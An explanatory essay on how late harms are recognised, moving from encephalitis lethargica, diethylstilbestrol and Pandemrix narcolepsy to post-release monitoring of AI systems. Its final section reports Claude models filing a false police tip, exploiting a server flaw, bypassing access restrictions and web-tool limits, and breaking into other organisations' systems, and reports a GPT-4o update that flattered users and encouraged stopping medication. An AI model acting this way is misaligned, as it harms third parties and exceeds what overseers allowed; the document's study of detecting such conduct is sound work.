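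Other doctors found a first illness in more patients by interpreting old illnesses more freely. In 1934 Hall reported that only about 5% of his 480 patients with parkinsonism had no past illness that could be "construed" as the acute infection, a standard that almost any bad cold would meet. In 1928 Ziegler, at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, found no acute attack in about 15% of such patients. Some of the attacks he accepted had originally been diagnosed as measles, sore eyes, diarrhoea, appendicitis or a head injury. In 1965 the neurologists Duvoisin and Yahr relied on Hall and Ziegler to argue that few patients lacked a first illness. Vilensky and colleagues object that Hall and Ziegler diagnosed that illness retrospectively, in light of the parkinsonism.

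Doctors believed that encephalitis lethargica caused this kind of parkinsonism, but their reasoning was circular. When a patient had the typical signs but no history of the disease, they concluded that the attack had been too mild to notice. They then counted the patient as another case that had followed encephalitis lethargica, which made the link look stronger and meant that no patient could be evidence against it. An investigator who blamed an AI system for every loss of skill among its users would make the same mistake.

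Sometimes doctors had to assume that acute attacks had gone unnoticed across a whole region. Galicia, in Spain, had more than 100 postencephalitic patients in 1920 but almost no cases of the acute disease. Von Economo noted a similar puzzle in Buenos Aires. Either nearly every attack in these places had escaped notice, or something else had caused much of the parkinsonism.

Investigators in Vilhelmina had found that mild attacks did happen, so it was reasonable to suspect a missed attack in a particular patient. But that suspicion came from the theory itself, so it was a mistake to count it as evidence for the theory.

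The doctors had many patient recollections to draw on, but recall bias can make them unreliable. Vilensky and colleagues illustrate this with research on American veterans of the 1991 Gulf War. Among those who had served only in the months before the fighting, 28% reported exposure to chemical weapons and 12% reported taking an antidote to nerve agents, although neither exposure had yet occurred. In another study, researchers used adults' recollections to diagnose childhood attention deficit disorder, and only 27% of those diagnosed had actually had it.

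The early reports of postencephalitic parkinsonism had no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether these patients remembered more fevers than other people did. Rogers and colleagues added a comparison group from the same archive. In the year or so before their disease began, 31.8% of the encephalitis patients had a recorded feverish illness, compared with 12% of 65 patients with other diagnoses. The odds of a recorded fever were 2.7 times as high in the encephalitis group (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 7.20). Adjusting for age lowered the ratio to 2.43, and the interval then included 1, which means no difference.

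The result could thus be due to chance or to the way doctors kept records. Many doctors suspected that influenza and encephalitis were connected, and they recorded the presence or absence of influenza more often in patients with encephalitis. Comparing the two groups does not remove this bias, because it affects one group more than the other.

In 1967 Hoehn and Yahr published a review of patients with parkinsonism at a New York clinic. They found that doctors in the 1930s and 1940s had diagnosed many of these patients with postencephalitic parkinsonism only because the disease had started at a young age. These people had no history of encephalitis and no oculogyric crises, and looked just like later patients with early-onset Parkinson's disease.

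There is still good evidence for a real link. Ten of the 18 Glasgow patients with parkinsonism developed it after doctors had put them on the register, so the evidence of their first illness did not depend on memory. Some notifications were wrong, but 18 cases of parkinsonism in five years would be very unlikely among 65 ordinary people of almost any age. Memory also matters less for patients who became rigid during the acute attack, because doctors saw it happen.

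Postencephalitic parkinsonism also looks different from Parkinson's disease under the microscope. Estupinan and colleagues explain that it leaves widespread tangles of protein in nerve cells but no Lewy bodies, the round deposits typical of Parkinson's disease. *Accuracy of the clinical diagnosis of postencephalitic parkinsonism* (1998) compared neurologists' diagnoses with the pathology. Based on a patient's first visit, the neurologists identified 86% of the postencephalitic cases on average and never gave that diagnosis to a patient with another disease. The most useful signs were onset before middle age, an illness lasting more than ten years and oculogyric crises.

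Most of the confirmed patients in that study had a history of encephalitis lethargica. The pathology is strong evidence that postencephalitic parkinsonism was a distinct disease, but weaker evidence about its cause, because the patients' histories may have the same faults as Neal's.

Vilensky and colleagues accept that encephalitis lethargica probably contributed to most cases. They reject the idea that it was the only cause or that an attack inevitably led to parkinsonism, and they suggest that inherited susceptibility and other exposures, perhaps including influenza, also played a part. The evidence fits this view better than it fits a one-to-one link or no link.

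### Influenza, mumps and the islands of Samoa

Influenza seemed the obvious cause because the pandemic of 1918–19 overlapped with the epidemic of encephalitis lethargica, and a fifth of Neal's patients remembered influenza as their first illness.

The most striking evidence that influenza was the cause comes from Samoa. A quarantine largely kept the pandemic out of American Samoa, while Western Samoa, 70 kilometres away, suffered severely. Ravenholt and Foege compared the two territories' death records in 1982, as Karlsson and Häggström Gunfridsson recount. They found two deaths attributed to encephalitis lethargica in American Samoa and 78 in Western Samoa, and concluded that the influenza pandemic had caused both the encephalitis and the later parkinsonism.

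The contrast is large, but it is not enough by itself to support that conclusion. Western Samoa had more people, so the raw numbers exaggerate the difference in risk. A quarantine that stopped influenza would also have stopped any other infection that arrived by ship, including an unknown one that caused encephalitis lethargica. Doctors who had just lived through a severe epidemic may also have classified deaths differently from doctors who had not.

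The dates of the early cases are a serious difficulty for the influenza theory. Casals and colleagues cite a count of 10 reported cases of encephalitis lethargica in 1915, 28 in 1916, 99 in 1917 and 110 in the first three months of 1918. These 247 cases came before the first wave of influenza, which they date from May 1918. Influenza also seems to have spread from America to Europe, whereas encephalitis lethargica spread from Europe to America. Supporters of the theory can reply that respiratory outbreaks in Europe in 1916 and 1917 were early influenza, but nobody could test for the virus then.

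The large number of patients who had had influenza is weak evidence that it caused their disease, because many of them would have had it anyway. Casals and colleagues put the number infected in the pandemic at 500 million or more, over a quarter of the world's population. At Queen Square, the notes of 36.8% of the encephalitis patients recorded influenza at some time in their lives.

Laboratory studies have mostly failed to find influenza virus in the patients' brains. An exception came in 1974, when Gamboa and colleagues applied antibodies against six strains of influenza A to brain tissue from six people who had died with postencephalitic parkinsonism. Antibodies against two of the strains, which researchers had adapted to grow in the brains of mice, reacted in all six brains. Casals and colleagues called the results "tantalizing" but wanted confirmation, partly because genetic material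 from a soldier who died in November 1918 had since shown that the pandemic virus closely resembled those two strains.

Laboratory studies did not confirm that influenza caused encephalitis lethargica. In 1989 Elizan and colleagues found no trace of influenza in the brain of a 17-year-old who had died on the seventh day of the disease in 1920, or in that of a patient with late parkinsonism. In blood tests, 29 patients with postencephalitic parkinsonism had much the same antibodies to influenza and other viruses as people with Parkinson's disease and people with neither condition. Rogers and colleagues report that later searches of stored brain tissue also failed to find the virus's genetic material.

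These negative results make it less likely that influenza infected the brain, but they do not rule it out. The samples were few and decades old, and viral material may have decayed. An infection could also have set off an immune reaction against the brain and then disappeared. *Encephalitis lethargica syndrome* (Dale, Church and colleagues, 2004) supported an immune explanation with 20 recent patients, mainly children, who had a similar illness. Nearly all had antibodies that reacted with the basal ganglia, the deep parts of the brain that help control movement. Later researchers doubted that these antibodies were relevant to the disease. Of the Queen Square patients, 45% might meet modern criteria for possible autoimmune encephalitis, but only three might fit its best-known form, in which antibodies attack the NMDA receptor on nerve cells.

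Karlsson and Häggström Gunfridsson looked for an explanation in the order of epidemics in northern Sweden. Influenza was the most common reported infection in the parish of Vilhelmina from January to May 1920. Mumps followed, with 361 reported cases between July and December. Then 185 people fell ill with encephalitis lethargica in February and March 1921. A Norwegian military doctor noticed at the time that encephalitis lethargica seemed to follow waves of mumps in Oslo. Karlsson and Häggström Gunfridsson suggest that one infection may have predisposed people to another, or that the two together provoked an immune reaction.

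The sequence is suggestive, but it comes from a single parish. Vilhelmina had about 5% of the county's population but 97% of its reported mumps cases in 1920. The epidemic may have been that local, or the doctor there may have reported mumps more diligently than his colleagues. If he was also more diligent about reporting encephalitis lethargica, his diligence would explain part of the apparent connection.

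Mumps stopped being notifiable in 1921, so nobody can check whether it also preceded encephalitis lethargica in other districts that winter. Across Swedish regions in 1920, differences in mumps accounted for only about 27% of the variation in encephalitis lethargica, and one region, Norrköping, had by far the highest rate of both. Karlsson and Häggström Gunfridsson accept that some of the Vilhelmina cases may have been complications of mumps or whooping cough. They do not claim to have found the cause, and they doubt that either influenza or mumps alone could have caused the epidemic.

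### The prediction that Parkinson's disease would disappear

In 1961 two Harvard neurologists, David Poskanzer and Robert Schwab, proposed, based on the epidemic, that nearly all Parkinson's disease came from an infection around 1920 that most patients had never noticed. They predicted that the disease would largely disappear once the people exposed to the infection had died, and that it would cease to be a major illness by 1980. According to Estupinan and colleagues, Poskanzer later offered a bottle of Scotch to any American doctor who could report a clear case in someone born since 1931, and he had given away 14 bottles by 1974.

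The idea rested on patients' ages. Schwab had helped survey 1,000 people with parkinsonism in 1956 and found that they were older than patients had been a few years earlier. Only one was born after 1927. He and Poskanzer then examined the records of 1,383 patients seen at Massachusetts General Hospital between 1875 and 1961. The average age at onset rose by 27 years between the early 1920s and the late 1950s.

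If only people alive in 1920 can develop a disease, the average age at onset should rise as they grow older, by up to 35 years over a 35-year period. The rise of 27 years is fairly close to that. If each generation instead develops the disease at about the same age, the average should hardly change. Poskanzer and Schwab therefore had a real pattern to explain, and others could test their theory's prediction.

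It had the same weakness as the search for missing first attacks. Only 11.2% of the patients had a known history of encephalitis, and Poskanzer and Schwab assumed that the others had been infected without symptoms. They were not sure which infection it was, and wrote that encephalitis lethargica and influenza were almost impossible to tell apart.

A mixture of two diseases can produce much of the same pattern. *Viruses, parkinsonism and Parkinson's disease*, a 2022 review, mentions an estimate that up to half of all cases of parkinsonism in the decades after the epidemic were postencephalitic. Suppose that in 1922 a hospital sees equal numbers of postencephalitic patients who fell ill at 30 and patients with ordinary Parkinson's disease who fell ill at 60. The average age at onset is 45. By 1957 the hospital sees no new postencephalitic patients, so the average has risen to 60 even though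 ordinary Parkinson's disease has not changed.

Other changes could account for the rest of the rise. More people were living to an age at which Parkinson's disease is common, and older people had become more likely to see a specialist. Hoehn later found that the most common age at onset between 1946 and 1976 was less than ten years higher than it had been around 1900. The early 1920s were a misleading baseline because hospitals were then filling with young survivors of the epidemic.

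In the early 1970s, several researchers published figures that seemed to support Poskanzer and Schwab. Others found little change in the age at onset, and a study of 495 patients in Warsaw failed to confirm the theory. Some death records suggest that one generation was unusually affected. In England and Wales, people born around 1900 were more likely to die of Parkinson's disease than those born before 1888 or after 1924. Encephalitis lethargica may explain this excess, but Parkinson's disease also continued to occur in people born too late to have caught encephalitis lethargica in the 1920s.

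The exposed generation has since died out. Rogers and colleagues report that the last survivor of the epidemic died in the United Kingdom in 2002. Estupinan and colleagues cite an estimate that between 4.1 and 4.6 million people over 50 in the world's most populous countries had Parkinson's disease in 2005.

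## 1960 to 2026: how medicine watches for late harms from drugs and vaccines

In 1971, ten years after he wrongly predicted that Parkinson's disease would disappear, David Poskanzer helped two Boston gynaecologists link a rare cancer in young women to a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy. The drug, diethylstilbestrol, was a synthetic oestrogen that doctors had prescribed for some thirty years to prevent miscarriage. Four clinical trials in the early 1950s had found no evidence that it worked, according to *Adverse Outcomes in Women Exposed to Diethylstilbestrol* (2011). Those trials could not have detected the cancer, because it appeared when the daughters were in their teens or early twenties.

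### What a trial can rule out

Before regulators approve a drug, its maker typically tests it on hundreds or thousands of people for months or a few years. These trials can show whether the drug works and which side effects are common, but they are poor at finding rare ones. A trial in which nobody is harmed is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

If none of the *n* people in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives this "rule of three" as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. If the true rate is *p*, the probability that all *n* people escape the harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

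If a trial of 3,000 people records no cases of a harm, the upper limit on its rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, about one in twenty trials of this size would record no cases, and if a million people later took the drug, about 1,000 would suffer the harm.

The rule also applies to studies after approval. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to observe 1,250 patients given the painkiller methoxyflurane. If none had liver trouble, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4 per 1,000. But the investigators expected about 16 cases in such a group even without the drug, so they added patients on other treatments for comparison. When a harm has a background rate, neither a few cases in a trial nor their absence shows whether the drug causes it.

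The limit of 3/*n* applies only to the people in the trial and only to the period of observation. It excludes cases that appear later, as the one-year review of Glasgow's encephalitis patients did. With diethylstilbestrol, the people who developed the cancer had not been born when their mothers joined the trials.

### Voluntary reports and the reporting ratio

Regulators therefore also collect reports from ordinary medical practice. Voluntary reporting grew after thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. It caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies before its makers withdrew it in 1961. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964. Health professionals, patients and drug companies now use it to report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator, as *Cancer-Therapy-Induced Cardiotoxicity* describes. They don't have to prove that the medicine caused the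 effect.

A regulator may hold hundreds of thousands of such reports and needs a way to pick out the unusual ones. One common method is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares how often a reaction appears among the reports for one drug with how often it appears among the reports for all other drugs. This invented example has four counts:

| | Reports of the reaction | Reports of anything else | Total |
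|---|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 99,800 | 100,000 |

The ratio is [a/(a+b)]/[c/(c+d)]. In this example, the reaction accounts for 20/1,000, or 2%, of the reports on the drug and 200/100,000, or 0.2%, of the reports on other drugs, so the ratio is 10. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* counted a signal only if the ratio was at least 2, there were at least three reports, and the result passed two statistical checks against chance. The example easily meets these criteria, which would justify an investigation.

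A ratio of 10 does not mean the drug makes the reaction ten times as likely. The ratio would be the same whether the 20 reports came from 10,000 users or ten million. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance explicitly advises against using reporting rates to estimate how common a side effect is.

The method fails when nobody suspects the drug. A doctor who treated a 16-year-old girl for cancer in 1966 had no reason to report a pill that her mother had taken before she was born. Without such reports, *a* and the ratio are both zero, however many people the drug has harmed.

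It also works badly for common complaints. Suppose the reaction in the example is headache, and headaches make up 20% of the reports on other drugs. A drug with 1,000 reports would then have about 200 reports of headache even if it caused none. If it had 18 more than expected, as the drug in the original example did, the total would be 218 and the ratio only 1.09, although the drug had harmed just as many people. There might not even be 18 more, because few doctors would think an ordinary headache worth reporting.

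### Eight patients in Boston

The cancer in the diethylstilbestrol case was a clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. Before 1966, Massachusetts General Hospital had never recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. Over the next three years Arthur Herbst, a gynaecologist there, and his colleagues saw seven young patients with this kind of tumour. According to the epidemiologist Clapp, one patient told her doctor that her mother had taken diethylstilbestrol, and the other doctors then began asking their own patients about the drug.

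In a 1971 paper, Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and Poskanzer tested the idea with a case-control study, which compares the past exposures of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. According to the summary in Arizona State University's *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, they studied the seven patients and one from another hospital, and matched each patient with four healthy women born within five days of her at the same hospital. They interviewed the mothers of all 40 women about their pregnancies, including drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages.

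Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken diethylstilbestrol, compared with none of the other 32 mothers. So in seven of the groups of five, only the patient's mother had taken the drug. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance that the one mother who took it would be the patient's in all seven groups would be one in 5⁷, or about one in 78,000.

The study had two weak points. The mothers had to remember a pregnancy from 15 to 22 years earlier, though it is hard to see how recall bias could produce a difference this complete. The patients' mothers had also had more bleeding and more earlier miscarriages, so a troubled pregnancy might have caused the cancer. However, doctors prescribed the drug for these problems, which would explain why they went together. Women had also miscarried long before the drug came into use, yet doctors had hardly ever seen this cancer in young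 women until then.

Later that year the US Food and Drug Administration told doctors not to prescribe the drug in pregnancy. The latency was about 15 to 22 years, but the recognition delay, counted from the first Boston patient, was only about five years. The cancer was so rare in young women that a handful of cases in one hospital stood out.

A case-control study can begin with eight patients because they are already ill, but it cannot show how many exposed people will fall ill. Herbst and his colleagues reported that they could find only one case of the cancer at another Boston hospital, where doctors had given the drug to 675 women.

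To learn about the other risks, researchers have had to follow thousands of exposed mothers and their children for decades. Clapp lists higher rates of breast cancer, infertility, premature birth, stillbirth and early menopause among the daughters. All of these also happen to unexposed women, so no single doctor would have noticed an excess. Long follow-up also picks up late cases. *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) reports that the daughters who developed the cancer were mostly diagnosed between 14 and 22, but that a review of 420 cases found a small second peak at 42, which a study that stopped when the women were 30 would have missed.

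### Narcolepsy in Finland and Sweden

In October 2009 Finland and Sweden began vaccinating their populations against pandemic influenza with GSK's Pandemrix. The vaccine contained an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Some months later, Finnish doctors began to see unusually high numbers of children with narcolepsy, a chronic disorder that causes daytime sleepiness and often cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle tone.

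European regulators had strengthened voluntary reporting for the pandemic. By the end of April 2010 they had received 14,543 reports about three vaccines, or 391 per million people vaccinated, according to *Safety monitoring of Influenza A/H1N1 pandemic vaccines in EudraVigilance* (2011). But narcolepsy was not among the conditions the European Medicines Agency had asked countries to watch for. *Narcolepsy and H1N1 influenza immunology a decade later* recounts that the sleep specialist Markku Partinen was the first to suspect a link, in one child in December 2009, and that Finnish neurologists discussed it in February 2010. The Swedish authorities made the concern public in August 2010, long after the vaccination campaign.

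Gadroen, Straus and colleagues, in *Patterns of spontaneous reports on narcolepsy following administration of pandemic influenza vaccine*, found that reports of narcolepsy in the European database increased only after national authorities had raised the alarm. None of the reports contained enough information to confirm the diagnosis by the standard definition. The European regulator had 81 reports by mid-September 2010, when Sleep Review covered the regulator's first conclusion in *Evidence Insufficient to Draw Link Between Flu Shot and Narcolepsy*, and more than 600 by August 2012.

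The Nordic countries could test the link quickly because every resident has a personal identity number, which lets researchers match vaccination registers with registers of hospital diagnoses. *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence* (Nohynek, Jokinen and colleagues, 2012) used this method to study all 915,854 people in Finland born from 1991 to 2005, 75% of whom had received the vaccine. Two specialists reviewed the records of every new patient and confirmed 67 cases from 2009 and 2010.

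The main analysis ended on 15 August 2010, the day before the link reached the Finnish news. It compared 46 cases in vaccinated children with seven in unvaccinated ones. Each child counted as unvaccinated until the day of the injection, and Nohynek and colleagues divided the cases in each group by the total time children had spent in it. The rates were 9.0 per 100,000 person-years for vaccinated children and 0.7 for unvaccinated ones, a ratio of 12.7 (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 30.8). The difference amounted to about one extra case for every 16,000 children vaccinated. A trial with 3,000 vaccinated children would have had about a 17% chance of including at least one such case.

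Six of the seven unvaccinated cases dated from before the campaign. Among the 227,288 children who never had the vaccine, only one more case appeared by August 2010. There would have been about 21 if these children had developed the disease at the same rate as the vaccinated children.

A Swedish study linked registers covering 5.8 million people, 3.3 million of them vaccinated. Vaccinated people under about 20 developed narcolepsy at 2.92 times the rate of unvaccinated ones, according to *New Swedish Registry study confirms increased risk of narcolepsy in children*, a comment by the European Union's disease control agency, ECDC. The Swedish ratio was far below the Finnish one, and critics suspected publicity had inflated both.

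### How much did publicity inflate the estimate?

Publicity could distort the results in two ways. Parents who had heard of the link might take a sleepy child to a doctor sooner if the child had been vaccinated, so vaccinated cases would enter a short study while many unvaccinated ones were still undiagnosed. Parents might also remember the sleepiness as starting after the injection when it had started before.

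Wijnans, Dodd and colleagues (2016), in *Pandemic influenza vaccine & narcolepsy*, simulated 100,000 young people for whom the vaccine had no effect, so the true ratio was 1. They assumed that half had received it and that narcolepsy took a median of ten years to diagnose. When publicity shortened the time to diagnosis by about 90% for vaccinated cases, the simulated study produced a ratio of 2.24. When about 60% of vaccinated cases instead misdated their first symptoms, the ratio was 4.31. The two errors together produced a ratio of 28.4, more than twice the Finnish estimate.

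Bias could therefore create a large ratio, but the conditions in Finland were less extreme. Vaccine coverage there was 75%, and at that level faster diagnosis alone raised the simulated ratio only to 1.26. Nohynek and colleagues also limited misdating by counting from the first time a nurse or doctor recorded the sleepiness. But a child who was already sleepy before the injection and first saw a nurse or doctor afterwards would still count as a vaccinated case.

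Wijnans and colleagues also point out that ending the study before the publicity does not remove the bias. A child who first saw a nurse in June 2010 entered the Finnish study only if a doctor made the diagnosis by the end of that year. Publicity made a diagnosis by then more likely, because the average wait between referral and diagnosis fell from 122 days to 42 after the news broke.

Nohynek and colleagues replied that doctors had referred 18 of the children to specialists between Christmas 2009 and the end of February 2010, when few parents had heard of narcolepsy and hardly anyone connected it with the vaccine. At the rate before the campaign, Finland would have had only about seven new cases in this age group in a whole year.

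In *Application of Probabilistic Multiple-Bias Analyses to a Cohort- and a Case-Control Study* (2016), Bollaerts, Shinde and colleagues, a team that included GSK staff, tried to correct the published figures for several biases at once. The Finnish ratio fell by more than half but stayed clearly above 1, while a French one fell so far that it could be due to chance. Much of the Finnish reduction depends on the assumption that the study found about 92% of vaccinated cases but only 34% of unvaccinated ones. Even if that is right, the single unvaccinated case after the campaign began would represent about three, far fewer than 21.

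Longer follow-up offered a better test, because unvaccinated patients whom doctors had missed at first would eventually be diagnosed. For *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England* (2020), Stowe, Andrews and colleagues returned to three sleep centres eight years after the vaccine came into use. Specialists confirmed each diagnosis, and family doctors supplied the vaccination histories. The researchers then compared the vaccination rate among the patients with the rate among English children of the same age and medical risk.

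The ratio for narcolepsy that began within six months of vaccination was about 8, half the ratio an earlier study at the same centres had found. Stowe and colleagues accept that the earlier study probably detected cases in vaccinated people sooner. Over the first year after vaccination the ratio was 6.65, and they found no increased risk after that.

| Children and young people in | First estimate | Later or corrected estimate | What changed |
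|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 4.2 | 2.9 | One more year of follow-up |
| England, onset within six months | 16 | 8 | Follow-up extended to eight years |
| Finland | 13.8 | 6.1 | Bollaerts and colleagues' correction for bias |
| France (all ages) | 5.4 | 1.9 | Bollaerts and colleagues' correction for bias |

Publicity and short follow-up therefore probably inflated the early ratios, by about a factor of two in England, but they did not create the link. Even *Pandemrix™ and narcolepsy* (2016), a critical review of 12 European studies, accepted that the evidence pointed to an increased risk and mainly disputed its size.

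The English ratio fell, but the estimated number of children harmed rose from 1.9 to 2.9 per 100,000 doses. The early study had overstated the relative risk of narcolepsy in vaccinated children and had also missed those who were diagnosed late, as short studies can.

Researchers still do not know exactly how the vaccine caused narcolepsy. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health notes that narcolepsy also increased after the pandemic in some countries with little vaccination, including China and Denmark, so influenza itself may have contributed. In Sweden about 450 people have received compensation, according to *Characterization of the Increase in Narcolepsy following the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic*.

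### What drug-safety systems still miss

Linked registers rely much less on memory, because they record the exposure before anyone knows the outcome. They also give the number of people exposed, which voluntary reports lack. But they contain only what the health system records. The Swedish study had no data from general practitioners, so it could not count cases that only a family doctor saw. A drug that people buy without a prescription may leave no record.

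Register studies also need an unexposed group. Finland had more than 200,000 unvaccinated children to compare with those who were vaccinated. If every child had received the vaccine in the same month, researchers could only have compared the years before and after, and would have had difficulty separating the vaccine's effects from those of the influenza pandemic, which arrived at the same time.

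Researchers can search registers for harms that nobody suspects, but the more conditions they check, the more false alarms they get. The Swedish team examined more than 50 conditions besides narcolepsy. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three of 50 tests will look significant by chance. Several conditions showed small increases, and the team could not tell whether the vaccine or other differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people caused them. Narcolepsy stood out because the increase was large and neurologists had already pointed to it.

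Voluntary reports remain important despite their faults. *A pharmacovigilance study on probiotic preparations* describes reporting-ratio comparisons as still the main way to assess individual case reports. These comparisons still depend on someone having suspected the product.

The hardest harm to find is a small increase in a common illness years after the exposure. Suppose a sleeping pill raises the ten-year risk of depression from 10% to 11%. Among a million users, that is 10,000 extra cases, compared with about 60 extra cases of narcolepsy among a million vaccinated Finnish children. Few doctors would suspect a pill taken years before, so the reporting ratio would hardly change. A register might show a risk ratio of 1.1, but the differences between people who take sleeping pills and people who sleep well could easily produce the same ratio on their own.

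## 2020 to December 2026: what is watched after AI systems are released

The Finnish narcolepsy study needed registers of vaccinations and diagnoses, and an identity number to link them. A company that runs a chat assistant can record exposure in far more detail than any vaccination register, because it can store every word the user typed and the system returned, with the time and the account. But it has no register of outcomes, and it rarely learns whether the user later lost a skill, a job or their health.

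### Usage logs

Who holds the log depends on how the system reaches its users. OpenAI develops, hosts and operates ChatGPT, so it receives all the data from its use. When another company builds a product on an OpenAI model, as the language-learning company Duolingo has done, that company receives its users' data. Stein and colleagues point out that the host processes the same data, but users and the other company often expect the host not to examine the content. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download. A hospital that runs such a model on its own computers may have the only record of its use.

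Companies keep the text of conversations for weeks or years. Under its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can keep a conversation for up to five years if the user allows it to train on the text. Otherwise the period is 30 days. If its safety systems flag a conversation for breaking the rules, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven. OpenAI's terms that year set a usual limit of 30 days for keeping deleted ChatGPT conversations.

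These retention periods are long enough to catch most misuse but could be too short for a slow harm. If an AI system caused a harm as delayed as the diethylstilbestrol cancers, the company would probably have deleted the conversations long before anyone asked about them. Flagging conversations would not help much, because a student who keeps asking an assistant for finished essays usually breaks none of the company's rules.

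Staff cannot read millions of conversations even while the text exists, and users expect them not to. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying conversations in bulk. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, explain that Clio groups similar conversations in a fixed batch of transcripts, and that Claude then labels each group. Analysts can therefore discover uses nobody had thought to look for. Since 2025 Anthropic has used this kind of analysis in regular public reports on the work people do with Claude.

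Comparing batches from different times, however, does not show how individual people change. Suppose the share of students who ask for a finished essay rather than comments on their own draft rises from 20% to 40% in a year. The same students may have come to rely on the system, or new students may have joined who wanted finished essays from the start. The rising age of Boston's parkinsonism patients was ambiguous in the same way. The company could distinguish between these explanations by following accounts over time, but it still would not know how well the students write unaided.

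Companies do seem to follow attackers. A threat report by Anthropic (2026) describes misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. It gives the actors internal labels, which allow staff to recognise them again, and estimates how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of what they did. These estimates measure AI's effect on attackers' abilities. The report has no equivalent for ordinary users, who are not its subject.

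### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Detailed records do not guarantee quick recognition, as Anthropic found in 2026 with one of its own tests. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July an automated process had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about killings. The model filled in the site's form as if it might have information about one of the cases.

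The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and stopped the process that had produced it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. The tip had gone into spam and never reached the centre that vets such information.

The incident had no latency, since the model's mistake was complete as soon as it submitted the form. The recognition delay was 72 days for Anthropic and 81 for the police, who called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The police had the tip in their files all that time, but did not know about it until Anthropic told them. In the 1920s doctors often had to reconstruct a first attack of encephalitis lethargica from a patient's memory, whereas this incident was already on record and someone had to check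 for it.

How long records are kept matters even over such a short period. The tip came from an internal test, so the retention limits on customers' conversations did not apply. If Anthropic had deleted the record after 30 days, it would have been gone six weeks before the discovery.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and switched off internet access in its internal tests until its monitoring could reliably catch such behaviour. It did not name the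 organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders have few details to help them check that judgement.

A more serious incident took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Staff found that set only in August, while gathering material to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

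Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the false tip. Either the search did not include that transcript, or the tip was not serious enough to count, since Anthropic considers such behaviour much less severe than a break-in. A company can search stored text again whenever it has a new question, but each search finds only the kind of event that someone has defined in advance.

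### Public incident databases

Outsiders who cannot see the logs mostly rely on what reaches the news. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts submissions from the public. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news stories about AI from around the world. The MIT AI Risk Repository adds its own labels to incidents from the AI Incident Database, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

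Anyone can read these collections, and their entries have no fixed expiry date. An entry usually describes an event connected with an AI system, and nobody traces the people affected afterwards. Dai and colleagues give the example of the New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. That entry concerns how the police used the software rather than a particular failure of it.

Researchers can count these events by type and severity, but the counts are hard to interpret. If reports about hiring software double in a year, the software may have become worse, more employers may have bought it, or journalists may have become more interested. The databases do not record how many people were exposed, a weakness they share with voluntary reports of drug side effects.

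A slow harm can enter a news-based database only after someone has recognised it and a journalist has investigated it, so these databases are likely to lag, as the European reports of narcolepsy did. A hospital whose doctors gradually forgot how to read scans would not appear until someone outside it noticed.

### Complaints from users

Users sometimes notice a problem before the company does. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. People soon complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not identified the problem in advance, and it withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues consider the users' complaints essential to the quick reversal.

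The problem was well suited to social media because it affected nearly everyone and people could post funny or alarming examples. A fault that affects a small group, or that makes a dull story, might never attract enough attention. Chat products also let users rate individual answers, but the ratings go to the company, which decides how long to keep them and whether to publish anything about them.

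Dai and colleagues propose pooling individual reports about one AI system. People who think the system has harmed them describe what happened, and an administrator combines the reports over time and acts when a pattern appears. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system or an outside body. A bug bounty, by contrast, pays people for finding faults and usually handles each fault separately. In June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme for pooling reports in mainstream use for AI.

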